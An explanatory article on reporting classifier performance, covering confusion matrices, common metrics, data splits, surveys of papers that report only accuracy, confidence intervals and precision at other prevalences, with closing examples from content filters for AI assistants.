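# Reporting classifier performance in machine-learning papers: confusion matrices, metrics and data splits

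## Classifiers, confusion matrices and data splits

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label an email as spam or not spam, a scan as diseased or healthy, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers in the machine-learning literature learn from a labelled data set, a collection of cases for which someone has already recorded the true class. Researchers who present a new classifier usually report its performance in a few numbers, such as an accuracy of 89%. They calculate these numbers from a table of the classifier's right and wrong answers on a chosen set of labelled cases. A reader who has the table and knows where its cases came from can work out most of the other common scores, which is not possible from the accuracy alone.

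### Scores, thresholds and the four counts

When there are two classes, researchers call one positive and the other negative. The positive class is usually what the classifier is meant to find, such as a disease, and it is often the rarer of the two. Most classifiers first compute a score for each case, often a number between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the case resembles the positive examples they learned from. They then label cases that score above a threshold as positive and all others as negative.

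Researchers can choose among many thresholds for the same classifier. Lowering the threshold can add to the cases the classifier labels positive, but cannot remove any. Some of the added cases will be diseased patients whom the classifier would otherwise have missed, and some will be healthy people who now get a false positive.

Suppose that a classifier reads the scans of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. The prevalence, meaning the share of cases that truly belong to the positive class, is therefore 0.10. At the chosen threshold the classifier finds 80 of the 100 diseased patients (true positives, TP) and misses 20 (false negatives, FN). Among the 900 healthy patients it raises 90 false alarms (false positives, FP) and correctly clears 810 (true negatives, TN). A confusion matrix sets out these four counts by true class and predicted class:

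| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly positive** | TP = 80 | FN = 20 | 100 |
| **Truly negative** | FP = 90 | TN = 810 | 900 |
| **Total** | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The confusion matrix came out of studies of hearing. In *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, Miller and Nicely (1955) had listeners write down which of 16 consonants they heard through noise, then tallied each consonant spoken against each consonant written in tables they called "confusion matrices". Dobson (2024), in *Early Machine Learning and Artificial Animal Intelligences*, recounts that by 1963 the neural-network pioneer Frank Rosenblatt and his colleague Carl Kesler were comparing a network's errors on letters of the alphabet with a confusion matrix that the psychologist Eleanor Gibson had obtained from nursery-school children.

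### The common metrics

Nearly all the scores in classifier papers are ratios of the four counts. *An Overview of General Performance Metrics of Binary Classifier Systems* (Raschka, 2014) gives most of the formulas below. The last column shows their values for the 1,000 patients.

| Metric | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | 890 / 1,000 = 0.890 |
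| Sensitivity (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 0.800 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 810 / 900 = 0.900 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 170 = 0.471 |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.593 |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.850 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that the classifier identifies as diseased. It is also called recall, traditionally the preferred term in information technology, or the true positive rate. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that the classifier identifies as healthy.

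Precision is the share of the 170 patients the classifier flagged who have the disease. In the example it is less than half, even though sensitivity is 0.800 and specificity is 0.900, because prevalence is low. Healthy patients outnumber diseased ones nine to one, so a false-alarm rate of only 10% produces 90 false alarms, more than the 80 correct alarms.

If the same classifier, at the same threshold, were applied to 500 diseased and 500 healthy patients and kept its sensitivity and specificity, it would produce 400 true positives and only 50 false positives. Precision would rise to 0.889 and accuracy would fall to 0.850, but balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of sensitivity and specificity, would not change.

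The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the smaller of the two than the ordinary average does. In counts, the formula is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which gives 160 / 270 = 0.593 in the example, compared with an ordinary average of 0.635. The formula doesn't include TN, so if the hospital added another 10,000 healthy patients and the classifier correctly classified them all, F1 would remain 0.593 while accuracy would rise to 0.990.

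The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts. The biochemist Brian Matthews introduced it in 1975 to assess predictions of protein structure. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient of statistics, applied to two columns of ones and zeros: one column for whether each case is truly positive, the other for whether the classifier called it positive. In terms of the matrix,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

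The numerator is the product of the true positives and true negatives minus the product of the false positives and false negatives. For the 1,000 patients, this is 64,800 − 1,800 = 63,000. The denominator is the square root of the product of the four row and column totals, about 112,690, so MCC is 0.559. An MCC of 1 means that every prediction is correct, 0 is what random prediction would give on average, and −1 means that every prediction is wrong. MCC is undefined if any of the four totals is zero, for instance when a classifier never predicts the positive class.

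All of these metrics describe the classifier at one threshold, whereas the area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes its performance across all thresholds. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The example matrix gives one point on that curve, with a false positive rate of 0.10 and a sensitivity of 0.80. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) defines AUC and also interprets it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every positive above every negative has an AUC of 1, regardless of the threshold chosen later.

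AUC depends on the scores themselves, so the four counts can only narrow it to a range. The 1,000 patients form 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one diseased and one healthy person. In 64,800 of those pairs (80 × 810), the diseased patient scored above the threshold and the healthy one did not, so the ranking is right. In 1,800 pairs (20 × 90), only the healthy patient scored above the threshold, so the ranking is wrong. In the other 23,400 pairs, both patients fell on the same side of the threshold, so we can't tell from the matrix which one scored higher. Ignoring ties, the AUC could be anything from 0.72 to 0.98.

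Researchers have proposed many more metrics. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) lists more than a dozen and notes that even the widely used ones have all drawn criticism. Researchers still disagree about which metric is best.

### Reading a printed matrix

Authors differ on whether the rows of a confusion matrix hold the true or the predicted classes. The rows hold the true classes in the matrix above, in Raschka's matrices and in those of *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, but the predicted classes in the thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025). A reader who mistakes one layout for the other swaps FN with FP. This doesn't change accuracy, F1 or MCC, because swapping FN and FP leaves their formulas the same. But it swaps sensitivity with precision, so in the example the reader would conclude that the classifier finds 47% of diseased patients and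 that 80% of its alarms are correct.

The order of the classes also varies. The *confusion_matrix* function in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, puts the true classes in rows and sorts the labels, so the top left cell holds TN under the usual coding of 0 for negative and 1 for positive. Anyone who mistakes that cell for TP is in effect treating the healthy patients as the positive class, and will compute an F1 of 0.936 instead of the correct 0.593. Readers can usually work out the order from the row and column totals if the paper gives the number of cases in each class.

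Some authors report proportions instead of counts. The same function can divide each cell by its row total, its column total or the total number of cases. Dividing by row totals turns the example into 0.80 and 0.20 in the first row and 0.10 and 0.90 in the second. The diagonal then shows sensitivity and specificity, but readers can't calculate prevalence or precision unless the paper gives the class sizes elsewhere.

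A confusion matrix extends to any number of classes, with one row and one column for each. The documentation of scikit-learn has a toy case with six animals:

| | Predicted ant | Predicted bird | Predicted cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly ant** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Truly bird** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Truly cat** | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Correct predictions lie on the diagonal, and accuracy is their sum divided by the number of cases, here 4 / 6 = 0.667. The cells off the diagonal show how the classifier mislabeled each class. Here it mistook the one bird for a cat and one of the cats for an ant. To compute sensitivity or precision, researchers treat one class at a time as positive and the others as negative. With cat as the positive class, TP is 2, FN is 1, FP is 1 and TN is 2. With bird as the positive class, sensitivity is 0 and precision is undefined because the classifier never predicted a bird.

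### Training, validation and test sets

A classifier's confusion matrix depends on the cases used to evaluate it, and some sets of cases make the classifier look better than it is. Researchers usually divide their labelled cases into three parts. With 5,000 patients, they might put 3,000 in a training set, 1,000 in a validation set and 1,000 in a test set.

A learning algorithm uses the training set to adjust the classifier's parameters, the internal numbers that determine each case's score, until the scores fit the known labels well. A flexible classifier can achieve part of that fit by learning coincidental patterns in the training cases, such as a mark left by one scanner that happened to serve mostly sick patients. These patterns do not carry over to other hospitals' patients, or even to next year's. This is called overfitting, and it tends to make a confusion matrix look better on the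 training set than on new cases.

Researchers use the validation set to make the choices that training leaves open (though some fields use the word "validation" for the final test instead). They may compare several models, or several settings of one model, and keep whichever does best on the validation cases. They can also use the validation set to choose the threshold. *Mathematics of Data Science* suggests choosing the threshold with the highest F1 as a pragmatic rule when nobody knows how serious each kind of error is.

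The best score still tends to be a little too high, even though the classifier has not learned its parameters from these cases. If twenty settings are equally good, their scores on any finite set of cases will differ by chance, and the researchers will pick the setting whose score chance raised the most.

That is why researchers keep the test set out of training and out of every choice about the model, its settings and its threshold. Once those are fixed, they run the classifier on the test cases and count the four kinds of outcome in the confusion matrix. The 1,000 patients in the example are test cases, so the accuracy of 0.890 estimates how often the classifier would be right about further patients from the same population. The same four counts from the training set could not be used to estimate this.

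Setting aside a test set works poorly when there are few cases. A test set of 100 patients at the same prevalence would contain only ten with the disease, and each one the classifier missed would lower its sensitivity by 0.1. Cross-validation makes fuller use of a small data set by using every case for both training and testing. With 500 labelled patients and five folds, the researchers divide the patients into five groups of 100. They train on four groups, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test group once. This gives one prediction for every patient, from a classifier that did not train on that patient.

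Five-fold cross-validation also produces five classifiers, each with its own parameters, and researchers often train a sixth on all 500 patients for actual use. A cross-validation score therefore estimates how well the training procedure works on data of this kind, rather than the performance of any one classifier. To report one figure, researchers either average the scores of the five folds or add the five confusion matrices together and compute the score once, and the two methods can give different answers. Many researchers also use cross-validation in place of a fixed validation set to choose among models or settings. The best score then has the same selection bias as it would with a fixed validation set, so they still need test cases not used in that choice.

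## Why many papers report a single accuracy figure

The true and predicted labels used to compute a classifier's accuracy are also all that is needed to fill in a confusion matrix. Many papers still omit the matrix, and some report only accuracy. It is hard to say how many report only accuracy, because most surveys record which metrics papers use but not how often accuracy appears alone. The surveys do show that reporting habits differ widely between fields, which helps in judging the possible causes.

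### How common it is

The largest count comes from leaderboards. Papers with Code was a website that collected and ranked published results on benchmarks, which are public data sets on which many research groups test their systems. In *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020) analysed the 32,209 results the site held in mid-2020, which came from 3,867 papers and covered 2,298 benchmark data sets. The metrics appeared under 812 names, 63 of them for F1 alone, and the team sorted these by hand into 187 metrics.

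The site listed only one metric for 77.2% of the data sets, or 70.4% if variants of the same metric count separately. Accuracy was the most common metric, listed for 38% of the data sets. It was the only metric for 83.1% of those, or just under a third of all the data sets. The share was presumably higher among classification benchmarks, since the collection also covered tasks such as translation, which call for other metrics.

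These figures are a better guide to what the website recorded than to what the papers reported. If a paper had a full confusion matrix in its appendix but the annotator copied only the accuracy, the site showed one number. Blagec and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Nobody can repeat their count on the live site because Meta shut it down in July 2025, as Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) reports.

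Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML, which covers machine learning in general, FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency, and CHIL, on health. The model picked out the papers with two-class classifiers and recorded which metrics from a fixed list they used. A stronger model then reviewed the selected papers again, and the researchers checked a handful by hand. They judged the model reliable on accuracy and AUC, but found it was sometimes a matter of judgment whether a paper was really using precision and recall as metrics. Accuracy was the most common metric at ICML and FAccT, while AUC was the most common at CHIL. The researchers didn't record whether papers included confusion matrices, and they counted a paper that gave accuracy,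 AUC and F1 towards all three totals, so the results can't show how often papers reported accuracy alone.

In an older and much smaller review, *Natural language processing algorithms for mapping clinical text fragments onto ontology concepts*, Kersloot, van Putten and colleagues (2020) examined 77 studies of programs that link phrases in medical records to standard medical terms. Only 12 of the 77 articles (16%) had a confusion matrix, and only 11 reported accuracy. Most gave recall, precision and an F-score, so a missing matrix does not mean that a paper reported accuracy alone.

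A newer audit covers software defect prediction, where classifiers flag the parts of a program that probably contain bugs. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 101 papers published from 2019 to 2023, out of an estimated 1,585, and had two people read each one. The typical paper used three metrics. The lower quartile was two, so at most about a quarter of the papers relied on a single metric, and some of those may have used one other than accuracy. The table compares these results with those from the conferences and from clinical text.

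| Papers | Most common metric | Share using accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024, two-class classifiers (Flores and colleagues) | Accuracy | 55.8% |
| FAccT 2024, two-class classifiers (Flores and colleagues) | Accuracy | 61.3% |
| CHIL 2024, two-class classifiers (Flores and colleagues) | AUC (78.8%) | 33.6% |
| Software defect prediction, 2019–2023 (Destefanis and colleagues) | F1 (62.9%) | 39.2% |
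| Clinical text, up to 2019 (Kersloot and colleagues) | Recall (88%) | 14% |

Metric reporting is just as mixed in recent medical reviews. Accuracy was the most common metric in the cervical cancer studies covered by *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment* (2025), with 77 studies, about half of the total, using it. *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (2026) covers 37 evaluations of classifiers that detect signs of illness in speech. All but five reported F1, AUC or both, and some of those five reported more than accuracy.

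A direct count of papers that report only accuracy would require recording every metric in each paper and whether it includes a confusion matrix. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) sets out a protocol for such an audit. Its coding form has a field for whether a confusion matrix or a prediction file (the true label and the classifier's output for every test case) is available. The protocol includes a warning against treating a missing matrix as evidence that a result is wrong.

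### What leads authors to stop at accuracy

Custom is the best-supported explanation for reporting only accuracy. If earlier papers on a data set gave only accuracy, researchers with a new classifier can't compare it with the old ones on any other metric without rerunning them, which is often impractical. Only 19 of the 101 papers that Destefanis and colleagues audited linked to their code, and of the 67 papers with any links to data or code, 24 had at least one broken link. The researchers therefore report accuracy too, which gives later researchers another reason to do the same.

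People who summarize the literature face the same pressure. *Federated Learning for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026), a review of classifiers for microscope images of tissue, compares studies mainly by accuracy because that was the metric most of them had in common.

Researchers also seem to give the choice little thought. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) examines 42 papers by organizers of shared tasks, which are competitions where teams build classifiers for the same data. In 73.8% of the papers, the organizers gave no reason for their metric or used a stock phrase such as "As is standard". Only about one in nine gave a sensible argument. The most frequent metric in these papers was a version of F1, so they are evidence of how people choose metrics in general, not accuracy in particular. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a Classification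 Performance Measure*, also complain that researchers choose a measure because it is "widely used". They cite an earlier meta-analysis by Jamain, in which about 97% of the reported results were error rates (1 minus accuracy).

The differences between fields in the table fit this explanation, since researchers at ICML and CHIL both evaluate two-class classifiers but favour different metrics. They don't prove it, because a field can have good reasons for its choice besides custom. A hospital, for example, may prefer AUC because it wants to rank patients by risk and choose a threshold later. Custom also doesn't fully explain why papers report only accuracy, since the sixth author could report accuracy for comparison and include the confusion matrix as well.

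Leaderboards may partly explain why many papers report a single figure. Each leaderboard on Papers with Code covered one task, data set and metric and showed who held the top score, so someone aiming for first place needed to improve only that number. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that a research culture built around beating the current best score, with prestige and sometimes prize money for the winner, pushes authors towards summary figures and quick publication. This is the informed opinion of sixteen researchers, who didn't measure the effect. The counts by Blagec and colleagues are consistent with it but don't confirm it, because the site's format may have influenced which results annotators copied from papers that reported more.

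The leaderboard format is still in use, although the Papers with Code site is gone. In *Reviving Papers with Code*, a developer at the AI company Hugging Face, posting as nielz_r, describes using AI agents to read papers in bulk and generate new leaderboards.

Having many classes gives authors a practical reason to report only accuracy. *ML-based tooth shade assessment to prevent metamerism in different clinic lights* (2025) sorts teeth into 29 shades and analyses performance by accuracy, explaining that recall, precision and F1 for 29 classes would make its tables hard to read. Those three scores come to 87 numbers for every classifier, and a full confusion matrix would have 29 × 29 = 841 cells. With a thousand classes, the matrix would have a million cells, too many for a printed page but not for a downloadable file. However, averaging recall over the 29 classes would have added just one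 number per classifier, and the concern about table size doesn't apply to the two-class problems that make up much of the literature.

Burnell and colleagues cite the strict page limits and fast turnaround of leading AI conferences as reasons why authors don't report in detail. Destefanis and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They scored each paper on 27 yes-or-no questions about whether another researcher could identify, obtain and reuse its data, methods and results. Longer papers tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.42), and the median journal paper scored 0.556 out of 1, against 0.426 for the median conference paper. They conjecture that journals' looser page limits and repeated rounds of review may explain the difference. However, plenty of short papers scored well, and the score covers far more than confusion matrices.

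Confusion matrices for two-class problems take up very little room. The typical defect-prediction study tests five classifiers on ten data sets with three metrics, and so prints 150 numbers. Fifty confusion matrices contain 200 counts. But when all five classifiers are tested on the same cases, the totals of truly positive and truly negative cases are the same for each, and a reader who has those totals needs only TP and TN to work out the other two cells. The study could then print two totals per data set and two counts per matrix, which is 120 numbers, 30 fewer than the metrics require.

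Software defaults are a plausible cause that none of these surveys tested. In scikit-learn, a classifier's built-in *score* method returns accuracy, and so does the standard cross-validation function unless the user specifies another metric. A researcher can therefore get an accuracy figure without choosing that metric. But the same library can also print a confusion matrix, or a table of precision, recall and F1 for every class, with one line of code. To find out how much the default matters, someone would have to compare papers that used different libraries, or papers from before and after a default changed.

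The least charitable explanation is that authors report whichever number makes their work look best. Hand and colleagues ran four common classifiers on two public data sets and ranked them by ten measures, and the order changed radically from one measure to another. They quote Parker's warning that a researcher "could engineer 'better performance'" through the choice of measure. Burnell and colleagues add that many researchers fear others will find flaws in their systems if they release detailed results. Neither group shows how often authors act on such motives.

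The defect-prediction audit gives some reason to doubt that authors choose accuracy mainly because it makes their results look better. Defective components are almost always the minority in these data sets, and when positive cases are rare, accuracy is usually well above F1, as it was for the 1,000 patients (0.890 against 0.593). Authors who wanted the highest score would therefore favour accuracy, but 61 of the 97 papers on classifiers used F1 and only 38 used accuracy. This evidence is weak because authors may care more about their margin over rival methods than about the size of the score, and any metric might give the widest margin.

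### The case for ranking by one number

Anyone choosing a classifier needs to rank the candidates, but several metrics together may not produce a ranking. Hand and colleagues point out that one classifier may win on some measures and lose on others, which leaves the two unranked, or that the comparisons may be circular. For example, if three metrics rank classifiers A, B and C in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three metrics. A weighted sum of the metrics would remove the circularity, but it would also reduce them to a single number.

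So the useful question is which number to rank by, and accuracy is the right one under conditions that can be stated exactly. Let the cost of a false positive be c, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the cost of a false negative be 1 − c. The average cost per case, over n cases, is

R = (c × FP + (1 − c) × FN) / n

If the two errors are equally bad, c is 1/2 and R is half the error rate, so accuracy = 1 − 2R. For the 1,000 patients, R is (45 + 10) / 1,000 = 0.055 and accuracy is 0.890, as before. Ranking classifiers by accuracy is then the same as ranking them by the harm they do. Flores and colleagues use this identity to show that people who judge classifiers by accuracy are assuming the two errors are equally bad.

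When one kind of error is worse than the other, the classifier with lower accuracy can be the better one. A second classifier might find only 50 of the 100 diseased patients but raise just 30 false alarms. Its accuracy would be 0.920, higher than the first one's 0.890. If missing a diseased patient is nine times as bad as a false alarm, c is 0.1, and the average cost is 0.027 for the first classifier and 0.048 for the second.

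Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by each class's share of the cases. On a benchmark with equal numbers of positives and negatives, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and a classifier can't score well just by favouring one class. Hand and colleagues give the example of a speech recognizer that has to tell a spoken "yes" from a spoken "no", where there is generally no reason to treat the two classes differently. If the test recordings are evenly split, accuracy is a sensible way to choose between two such recognizers.

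Many papers may not meet these conditions. Hand and colleagues contend that in most problems one kind of error is more serious than the other, and Flores and colleagues think the conditions for accuracy rarely hold in practice. The 38 defect-prediction papers that used accuracy are unlikely to have had balanced data.

Another objection, which applies even to balanced benchmarks, is that accuracy ignores how confident the classifier was. With a threshold of 0.5, a positive case that scores 0.51 counts as much as one that scores 0.99. Blagec and colleagues note that critics prefer measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), because it rewards a classifier for giving probabilities close to the true ones. Such measures appeared in fewer than 15% of the papers that Flores and colleagues surveyed. The Brier score is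 also a single number, so this objection is about which number to rank by.

None of this is a reason to withhold the other results. An author can name the deciding metric before running the test, rank the classifiers by it, and print the confusion matrices alongside. The circle of A, B and C appears only if someone tries to rank by all three metrics at once, which publishing them doesn't require. The extra results help readers who weigh the two kinds of error differently from the author. A hospital that regards a missed patient as nine times as bad as a false alarm would want the first of the two classifiers above. It could work that out from the published counts, but not from accuracies of 0.890 and 0.920.

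Destefanis and colleagues therefore recommend that authors publish all their confusion matrices, so that others can compute the metrics they prefer. Burnell and colleagues go further and want authors to release the result for every test case, in supplementary files or a public repository if the paper has no room. They concede that privacy sometimes rules this out, and that researchers get little credit for cleaning and documenting such files. The amount of data is manageable, though. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces an archive of 10 million individual responses to 155,000 test items from widely used benchmarks.

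## What the full confusion matrix adds to an accuracy figure

The classifier in the earlier example had an accuracy of 0.890 on 100 diseased and 900 healthy patients, so it classified 890 patients correctly. It could have had this accuracy while detecting any number of the diseased patients, from 0 to 100. Each possible TP gives exactly one matrix, because TN must equal 890 − TP, so 101 different confusion matrices have this accuracy. The table shows the two extremes and the original example.

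| TP | FN | FP | TN | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 890 | 0 | 0.989 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.471 |
| 100 | 0 | 110 | 790 | 1.000 | 0.878 | 0.476 |

The classifier in the first row is useless because all ten of its alarms are false. A program that called everyone healthy would be more accurate, at 0.900. The classifier in the last row finds every diseased patient and raises only 20 more false alarms than the original classifier.

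Once the class totals are known, TP and TN determine the other two cells of the matrix, so it has what Hand and colleagues call two degrees of freedom. Accuracy gives only the sum of TP and TN. A second score, such as sensitivity, is usually enough to calculate both, so researchers can recover some matrices that authors didn't publish.

When a paper omits the class totals, more confusion matrices are possible. Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022) point out in *Never Mind the Metrics—What About the Uncertainty?* that the matrix then has three degrees of freedom, and that just 100 cases can produce 176,851 different matrices. For 1,000 cases and an accuracy of 0.890, the 890 correct answers can be divided between TP and TN in 891 ways and the 110 errors between FN and FP in 111 ways, giving 98,901 possible matrices.

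The range of sensitivities possible at a given accuracy depends on how the number of errors compares with the size of the smaller class, here the diseased patients. In the example there are 110 errors and only 100 diseased patients, so the classifier could have missed all of them or none, and sensitivity could be anything from 0 to 1. If accuracy were 0.990, there would be ten errors and only 11 possible matrices, and sensitivity would be at least 0.90. But if only ten of the 1,000 patients had the disease, a classifier with the same accuracy could have missed all ten.

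### More than two classes

In a confusion matrix for K classes, if the class totals are known, one cell in each row can be worked out from the others. That leaves K(K − 1) free numbers, or 6 for three classes and 90 for ten, and accuracy fixes only one combination of them.

Much of what a confusion matrix adds is which classes the classifier mistakes for which. For example, a classifier that sorts 300 security incidents, 100 in each of three categories, and makes 40 errors has an accuracy of 0.867. If all 40 errors are mix-ups between the first two categories, a reader who doesn't need to tell those two apart can add their rows and columns together, which leaves no errors. If the classifier instead put 40 incidents from the third category into the first two, merging those two leaves all 40 errors.

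*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* describes a classifier that sorts incidents involving language models into the entries of the OWASP Top 10, a list of security risks. The classifier has trouble separating two entries, the exposure of a system's hidden instructions and the overriding of those instructions by an attacker. Its precision also ranges from 93% for the best entry to 13% for the worst, so a single accuracy figure would be a poor guide to how far to trust a particular label.

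### Metrics and error costs of the reader's choice

Readers who have the counts can compute every threshold-based metric, including ones the paper doesn't report, and can apply their own error costs. The next table gives the average cost per patient for the same three matrices and for a program that flags nobody. As before, a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c.

| Classifier | Missed patient nine times as bad (c = 0.1) | Errors equally bad (c = 0.5) | False alarm nine times as bad (c = 0.9) |
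|---|---|---|---|
| TP 0, TN 890 | 0.091 | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| TP 80, TN 810 | 0.027 | 0.055 | 0.083 |
| TP 100, TN 790 | 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.099 |
| Flags nobody | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.010 |

The three classifiers tie when missed patients and false alarms are equally bad, because they have the same accuracy. When missed patients matter more, the third is the best by a wide margin. The order reverses when false alarms matter more, and flagging nobody would then be better than using any of the three at these thresholds.

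### An interval for each rate

The classifier in the example found 80 of 100 diseased patients, but with another 100 it might have found 75 or 86. Readers can estimate the size of this chance variation if they know how many cases each rate rests on. A common choice is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate p based on n cases, its 95% limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

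Sensitivity, at 80 out of 100, has an interval of about 0.71 to 0.87. Specificity, based on 900 healthy patients, has a narrower interval of 0.88 to 0.92, and precision, based on 170 flagged patients, has an interval of 0.40 to 0.55. Readers can calculate the interval for accuracy, 0.87 to 0.91, from the accuracy and the total number of cases, but it is a misleading guide to sensitivity. Lovell and colleagues note more generally that a large test set can still contain few cases of a rare class, which leaves the classifier's ability to detect that class uncertain.

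Papers have often ignored this uncertainty. In *Classifier uncertainty*, Tötsch and Hoffmann (2021) collected 24 classifiers from peer-reviewed papers in chemistry, biology and medicine. They searched Google Images for two-class confusion matrices and kept those with fewer than 500 test cases. The test sets had 8 to 350 cases, and the original researchers had calculated confidence intervals for only one of the 24 classifiers.

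Tötsch and Hoffmann calculated the missing intervals from the printed counts. They used a Bayesian method that treats every value of a rate as equally likely before updating on the observed cases. The 95% intervals were often more than 20 percentage points wide and sometimes more than 60. One classifier had a 14% chance of being worse than random guessing.

One published method judges whether a cocaine sample is of high purity, which some courts may treat as evidence of intent to sell. Its confusion matrix has 26 true positives, no false negatives, 2 false positives and 6 true negatives, so sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 75%. The uncertainty interval for sensitivity is 89% to almost 100%. The interval for specificity is much wider, at 43% to 95%, because the test included only eight low-purity samples. The method could therefore wrongly label more than half of low-purity samples as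 high-purity, though this is unlikely.

The researchers acknowledge that their collection may not be representative. An image search can only find papers that printed a matrix, and they deliberately chose small test sets. The study is good evidence that serious papers omitted intervals that would have mattered, but it can't show how common this was. Some recent papers do include intervals. For example, *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), an evaluation of a commercial filter for fraud and bullying, reports a Wilson interval with every sensitivity and false positive rate.

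Tötsch and Hoffmann find that, as a rule of thumb, the interval for a rate based on n cases is at most about 2/√n wide, or 20 percentage points for 100 cases. A test set would need about four million cases to shrink the interval to a tenth of a point, which would justify printing a percentage with one decimal.

Even a large test set may not be enough to rank classifiers with similar accuracy. Tötsch and Hoffmann estimated that the winning entry in an image-classification competition with roughly 15,000 test images had a 93% chance of truly being the best. The order from fourth place down was considerably less certain. They simulated each entry's accuracy separately, although all the entries classified the same images, so the ranking may have been more certain than they estimated.

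All of these intervals cover only random variation in which cases ended up in the test set. They assume the cases are independent, so they are too narrow when, for instance, several scans come from one patient. A classifier trained on its test cases could have a very narrow interval around a badly inflated score.

### Precision at another prevalence

A test set often contains a larger share of positive cases than the data the classifier will be used on, because researchers add positive cases to estimate sensitivity reliably. Precision is then higher on the test set than it will be in use. Readers can correct for this with Bayes' rule if they know the sensitivity, the specificity and the prevalence in use.

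A randomly chosen person is a true positive with probability sensitivity × prevalence, and a false positive with probability (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Precision is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

At the example's prevalence of 10%, this gives 0.080 / (0.080 + 0.090) = 0.471, the same precision as calculated from the matrix. At a prevalence of 1%, it gives 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099), about 0.075. Among 100,000 people, 1,000 would have the disease and the classifier would detect 800 of them, but it would also flag 9,900 of the 99,000 healthy people. Accuracy would rise slightly, from 0.890 to 0.899, while precision would fall to less than a sixth of its value at 10% prevalence.

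When positive cases are rare, even a classifier with high sensitivity and specificity can be wrong about most of the cases it flags. Hand and colleagues give the example of a fraud detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate.

When positive cases are rare, a small error in the false positive rate makes a large difference to projected precision, so it helps to repeat the calculation at both ends of the interval for specificity. In the example, precision at 1% prevalence would be between 0.06 and 0.09. The range can be much wider. In three of the six harm categories in Tuzhykov's study, the commercial filter flagged none of the harmless English messages, so its precision on the test set was 100%. But each of these categories had fewer than 120 such messages, which is too few to rule out a false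 positive rate of 3.2%. At that rate, if 1% of messages were harmful, only about one flag in five would be correct.

The projection assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. This is reasonable if the proportion of positive cases changes but the mix of cases within each class does not. The assumption often fails when a classifier moves from a specialist clinic to mass screening. The clinic's diseased patients tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, so sensitivity may drop in screening. Patients at the clinic without the disease often have other conditions that resemble it, so specificity may improve in screening.

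Such differences can be large, as Tuzhykov's results show. Language models wrote all the test messages, and a company engaged by the filter's vendor commissioned the work. The filter caught 95.1% of harmful messages from perpetrators, but only 63.6% of those from bystanders reporting harm to someone else. The test did not use the optional settings that the vendor offers for such reports. The filter flagged 5.8% of the harmless messages that Tuzhykov made by slightly editing harmful ones, and none of 358 educational texts, accounts of past incidents and unrelated messages. A platform where most reports come from bystanders would therefore get a much lower sensitivity than the overall figure, whatever the prevalence of harmful messages.

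### A harmful-content filter in real traffic

The same calculation applies to filters that check conversations with AI assistants. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that scores users' requests and the assistant's responses for 14 kinds of harm. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of 1,716 safe requests, the filter caught 1,162 of 1,479 harmful ones (78.6%). With the same limit on responses, it caught 969 of 1,040 harmful ones (93.2%).

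Nearly half of the test requests were harmful, a much larger share than in real traffic. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examines 1.5 million user messages from 2023, mostly from a website where people compare language models. OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged 3.65% of them. The researchers warn against applying rates from such a site to AI use in general, since it attracts people who want to test what the models will do. *TWGuard* (2026) estimates that 7.2% of a collection of real Taiwanese data was unsafe.

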